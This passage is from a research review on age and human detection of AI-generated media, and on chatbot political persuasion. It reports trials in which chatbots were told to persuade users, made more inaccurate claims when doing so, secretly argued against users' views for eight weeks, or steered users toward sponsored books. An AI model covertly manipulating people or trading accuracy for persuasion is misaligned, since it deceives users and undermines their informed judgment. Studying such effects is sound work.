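The researchers showed 70 real photographs to ChatGPT-4o and Google's Gemini and asked each for a written prompt that would recreate each photograph. A system from the same company then turned that prompt into a picture. Participants practised on four portraits with feedback, then took the test without feedback or a time limit.

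The average score was 85.2%, but it varied widely with age. The breakdown below comes from Kim and colleagues' recount of the data, which includes three more people.

| Age | People | Correct | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% | 2.4 |
| 30s | 534 | 87.7% | 2.3 |
| 40s | 169 | 80.5% | 1.7 |
| 50s | 121 | 71.8% | 1.2 |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% | 0.8 |

(The last column gives the discernment of someone with that score and no leaning towards either answer. Calculating d′ person by person gives a slightly lower figure of 2.3 for people in their twenties.)

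Older participants were worse at telling real portraits from AI ones, but they were not more trusting, since people of every age were about equally inclined to give either answer. People in their fifties had a d′ about 1.2 lower than people in their twenties, a large gap compared with headlines, where an extra 31 years of age went with a d′ about 0.4 higher.

### Small screens, ageing eyes and confidence

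Accuracy fell with age much more steeply on phones than on computers. Among phone users, it dropped by 0.607 percentage points per year of age, or 24 points over 40 years. Among computer users, it dropped by 0.230 points per year, or 9 points over 40 years.

Picture size could explain this. The test showed portraits up to 450 pixels wide, or 350 on narrow screens, and participants could not zoom in. Afterwards, participants ticked the visual clues they had used. Kim and colleagues found that only one of the nine clues, skin and surface texture, was associated with better scores once they controlled for age, sex and device. Fine texture is hard to see on a small screen, especially for someone who needs reading glasses. If this is the reason, older people could close some of the gap now by using a larger screen. Part of the gap would also be an age effect, because today's 25-year-olds will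 need reading glasses too.

However, participants chose their own devices, and older people who take such a test on a computer may have more practice with technology than those who use a phone. Only 334 people used a computer, few of them over 40, and the researchers did not measure anyone's eyesight. An experiment that randomly assigned older people to small and large screens could separate the effect of screen size from that of practice with technology.

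Kim and Kim also asked participants how confident they were in detecting AI images and how often they came across them. People who reported more confidence or more exposure tended to score higher, and older people tended to report less of both. Among phone users, Kim and Kim estimated that confidence accounts for about 17% of the link between age and accuracy and exposure for about 5%, leaving nearly four fifths unexplained.

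Even the 17% is hard to interpret, because participants rated their confidence after the test. Some may have felt unsure because they had just found it difficult, in which case low confidence would be a result of poor detection rather than a cause. The 5% for exposure matters more to the argument about turnover, because familiarity with AI images is the study's closest measure of growing up with the technology. It may be an underestimate, since a single question with five possible answers is a crude measure of exposure.

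On phones, women in their fifties scored 7.7 points below men of the same age, and women in their sixties 16 points below, while younger women and men did about equally well. Ageing eyesight does not obviously explain this difference, so other factors may also matter. Kim and Kim suggest that future studies look at whether older women have had less contact with AI media and tools. The groups are small, so the difference itself needs confirming.

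The sample limits all of these results. People found the test through links shared in online communities and on social media, and their only reward was a score and a playful title. Nearly four in five were under 40. Older people who take an AI-spotting quiz for fun are probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age, so the true gap between age groups could be wider. But the younger participants may also have been unusually keen, which would make it narrower.

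### Faces that look more real than photographs

Even the oldest group in the portrait test did better than guessing. In another experiment, however, both younger and older adults rated AI-generated faces as more real than photographs, and older adults did so more strongly. The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* describes the experiment, whose results the psychologist Natalie Ebner and her colleagues published in October 2026. They showed 80 faces, half of them AI-generated, to 126 people aged 18 to 89, who rated how real each face looked while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

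Ebner's explanation is that an AI-generated face resembles an average of many faces, so it has fewer distinctive features, which makes it easier to take in and seem familiar. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites a similar account, in which viewers mistake average, forgettable faces for real ones.

When participants looked at AI faces, the scans showed less activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that helps people notice reasons for caution. The drop was larger in people who found the fakes more convincing. But it did not differ significantly between younger and older adults, so it cannot explain why older people were fooled more.

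The Florida result seems to conflict with the portrait test, where people in their twenties caught most of the fakes, but the two teams set different tasks. Kim and Kim told people to look for AI portraits and let them practise with feedback. Ebner's team asked only how real each face seemed, which is closer to what happens when someone glances at a profile picture. Someone might rate a bland face as very real at a glance and still catch it when looking for fakes. The images also came from different sources, and different generators make different kinds of errors. Older people did worse in both studies, but the Florida study suggests that young people's high scores may depend on being told to look for fakes.

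### Voices and video

*As Good as a Coin Toss* reports a wider test, in which 1,276 people judged images, video clips, audio clips and videos with sound. The researchers imitated a social media feed but left out captions, comments and any chance to check elsewhere, so people could judge only by what they saw and heard.

The average score was 51.2%, barely better than guessing, and ranged from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for videos with sound. People recognised 64.6% of the real items but only 38.8% of those containing AI-made material. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.1 and a clear bias towards answering "real" (c of about −0.3).

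Older participants did worse with every type of media, and the decline was steepest for audio and for videos with sound. Sound helped younger participants, who did best on videos with sound, but older participants did worst on those videos. The researchers suspect hearing loss, which is more common in old age than poor sight and less often treated. They also cite evidence that older people rely more on combining sight and sound, which makes them susceptible to illusions when the two do not match. Both would be effects of ageing rather than of generation. The researchers did not test hearing, and they suggest studying whether hearing aids or glasses improve detection.

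There is little research on age and cloned voices. The researchers believed they were the first to examine how age affects the recognition of AI-generated audio, although they cited one earlier experiment in which older listeners did worse. Their clips used strangers' voices, whereas a scammer who clones a grandson's voice imitates someone the listener knows well, over a phone line, with an urgent story. Knowing the voice might help the grandmother notice something odd, or fear might stop her from listening closely, and the study can't show which.

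Young adults sometimes do better than chance at telling real video from deepfakes. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, recruited 195 people aged 21 to 40 in Singapore, most in their twenties. Each watched two real and two deepfaked clips of public figures, collected from sites such as YouTube. Participants recognised 79% of the real clips and 72% of the deepfakes.

Participants who judged by the person's appearance, such as irregularities in the face, caught 84% of deepfakes, while those who judged by production quality caught 48%. Tone of voice was a better guide to real clips (81%) than to fake ones (69%). Chen and Goh included nobody over 40, so their results can't show how younger and older adults differ. They do suggest that young adults can often spot the deepfakes of celebrities and politicians that already circulate online, and that knowing how the person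 normally speaks and behaves also helps.

### Why scores range from 85% to 50%

Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, that US adults recognise images from early versions of the generator Midjourney as AI-generated about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is 54%.

This seems to contradict the 85% in the portrait test, which also used images from 2025. The ages of the people who took the portrait test explain part of the difference. If each age group counted equally, the average would fall to about 79%, which still leaves 25 points unexplained.

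The choice of images probably explains much of the rest. Kim and Kim used whatever portrait the generator produced from its own prompt, whereas a deceiver can make fifty and keep the best. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images (2025)* used intentionally difficult examples, including selected Midjourney images, and its 165 participants averaged 54% accuracy. They took about seven seconds per image. Fast answers were close to random, and people beat chance only when they looked for around 15 seconds, which is longer than most people spend on a picture in a feed.

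Accuracy also varies with the subject of the image, but not consistently. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people who took an online Microsoft quiz. Participants got 62% right, doing best on portraits and worst on landscapes. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, participants did worse on faces (46.6%) than on landscapes (54.7%). Different generators probably have different weak points, so a finding that people are good at spotting AI faces holds only for particular faces.

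Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, describes research led by Matthew Groh in which people correctly judged about five in six images. Accuracy varied with how complicated the scene was, how visible the flaws were and how long people looked.

| Source | What people judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Single portraits from two generators, after practice | 85% |
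| Kellogg Insight | Images of varying difficulty | about 83% |
| Chen and Goh | Deepfakes of public figures from the web (ages 21 to 40) | 76% |
| Roca and colleagues | Mixed images in an online quiz | 62% |
| Das | Images from models released since 2025 | 54% |
| *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* | Images chosen to be difficult | 54% |
| *As Good as a Coin Toss* | A simulated feed of images, sound and video | 51% |

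None of these figures is a general human detection rate, and comparing rows cannot show a trend over time. Das's comparison of older and newer models is better suited to that. It suggests that detection is getting worse and that any learning by the public has been too slow to keep up. Kim and Kim raise the possibility that people are adapting as they see more AI images, but they note that a single round of testing cannot show this.

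### Better fakes first widen the gap, then close it

Kim and Kim's results hint that the age gap widens as fakes get moderately better. Phone users recognised 80% of portraits from ChatGPT-4o and 88% of those from Imagen 3. Recognition also fell faster with age for the ChatGPT-4o portraits, by 0.756 points per year compared with 0.479. Over 40 years, that is a gap of about 30 points instead of 19. A study done when fakes are at that stage will therefore show young people pulling ahead.

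This cannot continue indefinitely, because guessing sets a floor. If fakes become so good that 25-year-olds score 54%, their lead over someone who tosses a coin is four points. Age also mattered less when scores were close to chance. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, it accounted for 4% of the variation in people's scores, whereas among phone users in the portrait test it accounted for about 24%. (The two tests differ in other ways, and among the computer users in the portrait test the share was also only about 4%.)

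People can score below 50%, the level expected from guessing, if AI faces look more real than photographs, as they did in Florida. Older people could then score even lower than the young, but the young would still do worse than guessing, so their lead would be little use to either group.

Young people already do no better than chance at recognizing some AI-generated images. In *Distinguishing Human From Machine*, Razak (2026) showed six human-made and six AI-generated artworks to 33 American high-school art students. They correctly identified exactly half of the AI works, as random guessing would, and about 70% of the human ones. They looked for distorted anatomy and overly smooth rendering, but these signs did not help them identify the better fakes. The sample is tiny, but these students were probably better prepared than most teenagers to recognize AI art.

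### Can training restore the lead?

If people can learn to see what the newest generators get wrong, the floor matters less. The most encouraging result so far comes from a 45-person study, published in *PNAS* in June 2026, in which Australian National University researchers successfully trained people to recognise AI-made faces.

Participants first judged a series of faces as real or AI-generated. They then worked through six blocks of 96 faces. The researchers told them whether each face was real and had them rate it on broad qualities. Participants tended to rate AI faces as more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive, and real faces as more expressive, distinctive and memorable. They then took the real-or-AI test again, and Yildirim reports that their average accuracy had nearly doubled.

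A score on such a test cannot exceed 100%, so if "accuracy" has its usual meaning, an average that nearly doubles must have started at about 50% or lower. Untrained participants were apparently doing no better than guessing. This fits the Florida finding and makes the training look cleverer. People tend to take average-looking faces for real ones, but once they learn that generators tend to produce such faces, they can treat that same quality as a sign of a fake.

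The method avoids one weakness of older advice, which relies on obvious flaws in the picture. Amy Dawel, the study's lead author, says in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* (Macdonald, 2026) that fraudsters may avoid pictures with such flaws. Macdonald adds that a software update or a different prompt can remove them. But a fraudster who has read about the study will also know to prompt for a crooked nose, a plain face or a strong expression.

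It is unclear whether the gain carries over to current generators. Neither Yildirim nor Macdonald names the system that made the faces. The researchers, quoted by Yildirim, explain that generators reflect the average of "the tens of thousands of faces" in their training data. That description fits older systems built only to produce faces, such as StyleGAN, better than general-purpose generators, which learn from far larger and more varied data. The study may therefore have used faces that are easier to learn to detect than today's. Feedback alone might also explain some of the gain, since anyone who sees hundreds of labelled examples will learn something about one generator's style. Yildirim notes that the method has not yet been shown to work on audio or video.

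Other evidence on training has similar limits. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May (2026)* summarises a 2025 experiment that compared teaching people about visual flaws, showing them how a generator makes faces, and doing both. All three improved detection, but the AI-made faces again came from StyleGAN.

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 intelligence analysts a broad 30-minute course on AI-generated images. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mostly because they recognised real images 14.2 points more often. If half the images were real, they caught only about 4 points more of the fakes. Learning to stop suspecting genuine pictures is valuable for people who have to decide whether to trust a photograph, but it does less to protect them from a good forgery.

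An exceptional ability to recognise faces seems to help little in detecting AI-made ones. The Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 125 people, 36 of them "super-recognisers" who have this ability. According to TechSpot, ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance, and super-recognisers did only slightly better than ordinary participants. Both groups were equally overconfident.

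### Clues that expire and caution that lasts

Young people's lead in detection could come from knowing what to look for or from being more careful in general. If it comes from care, it is more likely to last as generations turn over, because specific clues go out of date.

The portrait test suggests that young people did better because they were more discerning, not because they were more suspicious. They were better at recognising both real and fake portraits, whereas suspicion would have led them to call more of the real photographs fake. Texture was the only visual clue associated with better discernment. People who reported looking at eyes or garbled text, both common clues, did slightly worse than others.

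Texture may stop being a useful clue, as earlier ones have. An expert cited in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* says that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes have largely disappeared as giveaways. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of research on how people look at such material, found no single gaze pattern that reliably separates real from fake. Its studies mostly found that detection became harder as visible anomalies became rarer.

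Flaws in deepfakes can also protect people who are not looking for them. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which viewers found an educational video about viruses less credible when deepfake tools had left traces on the presenter. Those tools were crude by today's standards, and as newer ones leave fewer traces, viewers should become less likely to doubt such videos unprompted.

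Knowing about deepfakes does not replace these clues. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, people who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, compared with 51.1% for people who had never come across it. Young people who have grown up hearing about deepfakes may therefore be no better at spotting them.

Awareness might still prompt people to check, which none of these experiments measured. Every participant in the portrait test knew that some of the faces were fake, because the question on the screen said so. Outside a test, people have to think to ask whether something is fake. Ebner says that many older adults do not know that deepfakes exist, and she wants to teach people to think twice when something looks too good to be true. If young people are quicker to ask, they have an advantage that better generators will not remove. Older people could gain the same advantage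 from a leaflet or a conversation, without generational turnover.

That advantage protects people only if they also doubt their own judgment enough to check elsewhere, by calling back or looking up the source. The young adults in Chen and Goh's experiment showed little of that doubt. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence at 3.57 for real videos and 3.56 for deepfakes, although they mistook more than a quarter of the deepfakes for real videos.

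## Age, education and persuasion by chatbots

Even people who can spot every forged photograph could still be manipulated by a chatbot, because it can persuade them without forging anything. In randomised trials published since late 2025, a conversation of a few minutes with a chatbot has typically moved people's political views by several points on a 100-point scale. If growing up online protects people from deception in general, young adults should be harder to persuade in these trials. Very few of the trials compare age groups, and the main one that does found that chatbots moved older people less than younger people.

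### Nothing false to spot

Trials of persuasion measure how far opinions move instead of how well people tell true claims from false ones, because questions such as whether a government should pay everyone a basic income have no right answer. Someone who judges every sentence correctly can still come away with a lopsided view. For example, a chatbot could talk someone out of voting using only accurate statements.

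A chatbot answers the objection a person has just typed, whereas a headline is the same for everyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared British participants who read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI model with others who discussed an issue with the model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5.

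### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg's team ran three experiments with 76,977 participants between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with statements on one of 707 political issues, talked to one of 19 AI models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers had told each model which side to argue. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges without losing pay.

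Conversations moved opinions an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the average shift was 15.2 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed 26.5 points. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

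Extra training for persuasion made more difference than the size of the model. A small model that anyone can download moved people's opinions by about 6 points before this training and about 9 after it, as much as a version of the far larger GPT-4o. Rules for the big AI companies would not stop someone from running such a model privately.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences between candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Afterwards, the two groups' preferences differed by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The gap was about 10 points in the same comparison among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections.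 In Massachusetts, strong opponents of a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs became 15 points more favourable to it than opponents in a control group, though this result is based on 99 people.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, by the political scientists Vargiu and Nai (2025), compares these figures with the effect of political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. It notes that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

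Trials from 2026 show that chatbots can influence actions as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition on issues such as nuclear disarmament by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so a person who keeps their opinion may still take the action the chatbot promotes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 participants each chose one of five books. The share who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22%, about what random choice would give, to 61%, depending on the condition.

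### Why catching the false claims is not enough

Chatbots in the British experiments were most persuasive when they used many facts. Telling them to supply evidence and information worked 27% better than simply telling them to be persuasive, and it also worked better than storytelling or appeals to a person's moral values. Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots were less persuasive without facts. When they told the chatbot to avoid facts, the gap between the two groups shrank from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and 2 in Poland.

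Many of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. The system's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Claims were less accurate when the chatbots were more persuasive. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when told to persuade with information, compared with 78% under other instructions. According to Vargiu and Nai, in the elections that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

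The most persuasive conversations in the British data contained about 22 checkable claims each, of which 29.7%, or six to seven claims, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one claim, were inaccurate. A lateral reader could look up one or two claims during a conversation, but could hardly check all 22.

The evidence suggests that false claims are not what makes chatbots persuasive, so better judgement about what is true may not protect people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make facts up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Across all their experimental conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. Someone who rejected every false claim in a highly persuasive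 conversation would still face about 15 accurate ones, all on the same side.

### Who is easiest to persuade

Lin and colleagues examined which people their chatbots persuaded most. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits participants into groups to find where an effect is larger or smaller, and gave it each person's age, education, income, politics, trust in AI and everyday use of AI. In Poland, age mattered most, and the chatbot persuaded older participants less. In Canada, trust in AI mattered most, and the chatbot had a larger effect on participants who trusted AI more.

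The Polish result is the closest thing to a direct test of the turnover forecast, and it contradicts the forecast. But the result is fragile, because Lin and colleagues designed the analysis after the fact and label it exploratory. The analysis also covers only two of the four versions of the Polish conversation, and age did not rank first in the Canadian data.

One possible reason older people might be harder to persuade is that they have firmer party loyalties, as Lyons and colleagues found in their work on the sharing of dubious news. Another is that they already know more. Earlier experiments with ordinary campaign messages found that voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, and if chatbots persuade by supplying facts, a person who has followed politics for 40 years will find fewer of them new. If either explanation is right, people become more resistant as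 they age, whenever they were born.

The other trials tell less about age.

| Trial | Age | Education | Trust in AI or experience of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Older people moved less | Mattered less than age | Mattered less than age |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | Mattered less than trust in AI | Mattered less than trust in AI | People who trusted AI moved more |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No breakdown in the main paper | No breakdown in the main paper | No breakdown in the main paper |
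| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Controlled for | Controlled for | No result in the main findings |

The petition experiments gave the same overall result when the researchers adjusted for age and education, so chance differences in age or education between the groups do not explain the effect. The adjustment does not show whether the chatbots persuaded 25-year-olds and 70-year-olds equally.

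Hackenburg and colleagues also weighted their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education, and their main results barely changed. A very large age gap in persuasion is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one could have gone undetected. If their sample had 15 percentage points too few older people, and a conversation moved older people three points less than everyone else, the weighting would change the average effect by less than half a point.

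In some of the British conversations, the AI system could use a participant's age, gender, education, political knowledge and trust in AI to choose its arguments. This personalisation added less than one point to the persuasive effect, which suggests that old and young people respond to much the same arguments. The same argument could still move one group twice as far as the other.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) includes a small direct test of whether education and knowledge of AI protect people from persuasion by chatbots. The experiment centred on a training exercise in which people play the part of a language model. Participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate money, make a payment or choose a hotel. Education, experience with AI and self-rated expertise in AI had no clear link to whether the chatbot succeeded in any of the three situations. In the donation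 scenario, 41 of the 54 people without the training gave in. Groups of this size would reveal only a large effect of education, so the result rules out strong protection but not weak protection.

The British experiments recorded the ages of nearly 77,000 participants, enough that even a gap of a point or two in how easily old and young people were persuaded should be detectable. Publishing that comparison would be more useful for judging the effect of generational turnover than running more headline tests.

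### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Nearly all of these trials paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features and let registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

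The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote among the participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the campaign would have changed about 1% of votes and the conversation 21%.

The campaign was weak partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never saw it mentioned, although the researchers had picked a subject close to everyday talk about jobs and money. Even people who had at least one persuasive conversation moved only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a sentence or two in passing is much less convincing than a sustained argument.

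Participants in the secret campaign were slightly more likely than others to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably lose more users. People who had the open conversation were far more likely than the comparison group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, but it persuaded them anyway.

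An earlier pilot on the same platform comes closer to deception. For about a week, the researchers instructed the chatbot to give some people a selective account of the evidence, arguing that social media is good for mental health, and others a balanced one. They paid participants to discuss the subject. Those who heard only one side moved 0.17 standard deviations towards it, and the difference had almost vanished nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions. But eight weeks after the pilot, these people were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 standard deviations.

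Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracy, and the evidence supports them on covert steering by a mainstream chatbot. However, they changed only their chatbot's instructions, which told it to be restrained, and did not train it to persuade. A fraudster or propagandist who starts the conversation also doesn't have to wait for a chance to persuade.

### Practised and exposed

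The harm chatbot persuasion does to an age group depends on how much each conversation shifts its members' views and how many such conversations they have. Young people have far more of them. Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 58% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of news audiences in 48 countries and regions, 15% of people under 25 used chatbots for news each week, about twice the share in the whole sample.

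Suppose that practice halves the effect of each persuasive conversation on people under 30, and that a chatbot with an agenda reaches everyone who has used a chatbot. Since 58% of people under 30 have used one, the average shift across that whole age group would be 0.58 × 0.5, or 29% of the full effect. That is almost three times the average shift among people over 65, which would be 10% of the full effect.

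Practice may not help even that much. Velez and colleagues found larger effects among the people who had used their chatbot most before the campaign began, and among those who reported moderate use of AI before the study. People who trusted the chatbot moved 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who did not, though this difference and most of the others could be due to chance. As people used the chatbot over the four weeks before the campaign, their average trust in the platform also rose, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, more than their trust in AI generally.

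Together with the Canadian result, these findings suggest that familiarity could make people easier to persuade. People who find a chatbot helpful may come to trust it, and then give more weight to what it tells them about politics. The evidence for each step is weak. The rise in trust was small, and without a comparison group the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to use. Still, this would be the opposite of what the turnover forecast assumes, which is that familiarity makes people more cautious. The effect would be strongest among people who talk to a chatbot every day for advice or company, since they give it many more chances to influence them than someone who uses it to plan a holiday.

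Few chatbot conversations touch on politics, which limits young people's exposure to political persuasion. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. Older people's exposure may also catch up. People over 65 made up 19.6% of those who started Velez and colleagues' study and 21.6% of those who finished it, while the share aged 18 to 29 fell from 22.8% to 17.3%. When paid and given a reason to use a chatbot, older volunteers were more likely than young ones to finish the study. As more older people adopt chatbots on their own, the gap in exposure will shrink for reasons unrelated to generational turnover.

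### Telling people what the chatbot wants

The simplest protection is a notice, but its effect depends on what it discloses. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people they were talking to an AI system made almost no difference to how far the chatbot persuaded them, but a notice that also disclosed its persuasive purpose cut the effect by 6.8 points. People who knew the purpose argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot as colder. They also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

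The EU's new transparency rules require the notice that barely worked. Its weak effect fits an earlier experiment that Velez and colleagues cite, in which chatbots reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories even when those people thought they were talking to a human. Whether the speaker is a human or an AI seems to matter less than what it is trying to achieve.

A general warning can make a chatbot less persuasive without revealing anything about that particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had some participants read a short warning before their conversation. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans,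 the warning reduced persuasion by about 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect.

The warning halved the shift, but the absolute changes were small. It reduced the shift by 1.8 points in the first experiment, on housing policy, and by a little over 3 in the second, on 15 other political questions. Participants gave their final answers straight after the conversation, so the experiments do not show whether a warning still works a week later, when a person who has forgotten it opens the chatbot again. A campaign that wants to manipulate people will not warn them, so the warning has to come from a school, a platform or a public body.

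Even so, this is among the most practical findings on resistance to chatbots. A warning that takes half a minute to read made people more resistant, and no trial has shown that growing up with digital technology does the same. The result supports teaching, although the warning is much shorter than the courses that schools have tried. Orchinik and Rand pool participants of all ages in their main results, so the warning's value for pensioners is still unknown. Older people may learn more from it if they have less experience of chatbots, or they may already be suspicious enough that it adds little.

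### When the chatbot is right

Chatbots can also persuade people to hold more accurate beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in, then had an AI model argue against it with evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. Velez and colleagues report that, across nine trials of this kind, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That is a larger effect than the open conversation about basic income had in their own study, and larger than the effect of the lessons in Bihar on pupils' discernment.

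Unlike labels and detectors, a chatbot can respond to the reasons a particular person gives for a false belief. It could also help people of any age straight away, if they are willing to have the conversation. But the same technique can also persuade people of false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites a paper titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

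Anything that makes people resist chatbots in general will weaken chatbots' corrections as well as their manipulation. Orchinik and Rand cite evidence that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it, including when it argues against conspiracy theories. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct common economic misconceptions by arguing for the consensus among academic economists. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they believed it was politically biased.

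Orchinik and Rand's warning did not measurably reduce people's trust in AI overall, which is encouraging, but they tested it only on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. They call for tests of whether it also blocks helpful persuasion. The Polish result leaves the same question open about older people's resistance to chatbots. That resistance is useful if it comes from knowing more, but if their views are fixed, they will be as hard to correct as they are to mislead. In that case, a younger cohort that is easier to persuade could end up better or worse informed, depending on who runs the chatbot.

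## Whether the gaps follow birth year, and how fast turnover could act

Older people are worse than young people at spotting AI-made media but better at judging headlines. Generational turnover will change a society's resilience only if such gaps come from birth year and last for life.

Nobody has followed the same people for long enough to show directly whether the gaps follow birth year. Indirect evidence suggests that adults keep many of their attitudes for decades, but that their skills are less stable. Even on generous assumptions, generational turnover would improve a population's detection of AI-made portraits by well under one percentage point a year.

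### Settled dispositions and active updating

Sociologists use two models to describe what happens to people's opinions and habits after youth. In the settled dispositions model, people acquire a tendency early and keep it. Their answers to a survey question vary with their mood or the week's news, but drift back to the same baseline. In the active updating model, whatever changes a person's answer becomes the new starting point:

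- settled dispositions: answer now = lasting tendency + passing influences
- active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

Suppose researchers ask Ruth every two years how often she checks a story before passing it on, on a scale from 1 to 7. She answers 3, then 5. If her disposition is settled, both answers are rough measures of the same tendency, so the best guess for her third answer is 4. If she is actively updating, the best guess is 5. The turnover forecast depends on the settled model being roughly right, because young people's habits will help society later only if they keep them.

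Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested the two models on 183 items from the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey's interviewers questioned groups of people three times each over four years. Kiley and Vaisey calculated how much weight to give a person's second answer, relative to the first, when predicting the third. A weight of 0.5 means that both answers are equally informative, as the settled model implies, and a weight near 1 means that only the second matters. Most weights fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

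Between the first and second interviews, for example, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether abortion should be legal after rape. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 would have given the new answer again in the third interview. Instead 147 did, about 18 more than expected, which suggests that fewer than 1% of the sample had changed their minds for good.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 items. For most items, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change in two years. About 3.1 million Americans die each year and a little over 4 million turn 18, in an adult population of about 265 million, so every two years roughly 2% of adults leave and 3% arrive. Turnover is slow, but it can drive changes in attitudes because it is faster than lasting change within individuals on most items.

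Later work broadly supports this result. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a different statistical method to the same items and analysed each group of interviewees separately. The settled model fitted better in 71% of 536 cases and the updating model in 16%; the rest were inconclusive. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* examines the same question across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, and concludes that people often change but usually not by much.

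The two models can also apply to different stages of life. Where Kiley and Vaisey found an age difference, lasting change was usually more common among younger people. On whether other people can be trusted, for example, they found no sign of it after age 30. If habits of judging media settle in the same way, people now in their twenties are forming theirs while AI-made images and chatbots spread, and might keep them for 50 years, which would be a real cohort effect.

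### A gap that does follow birth year

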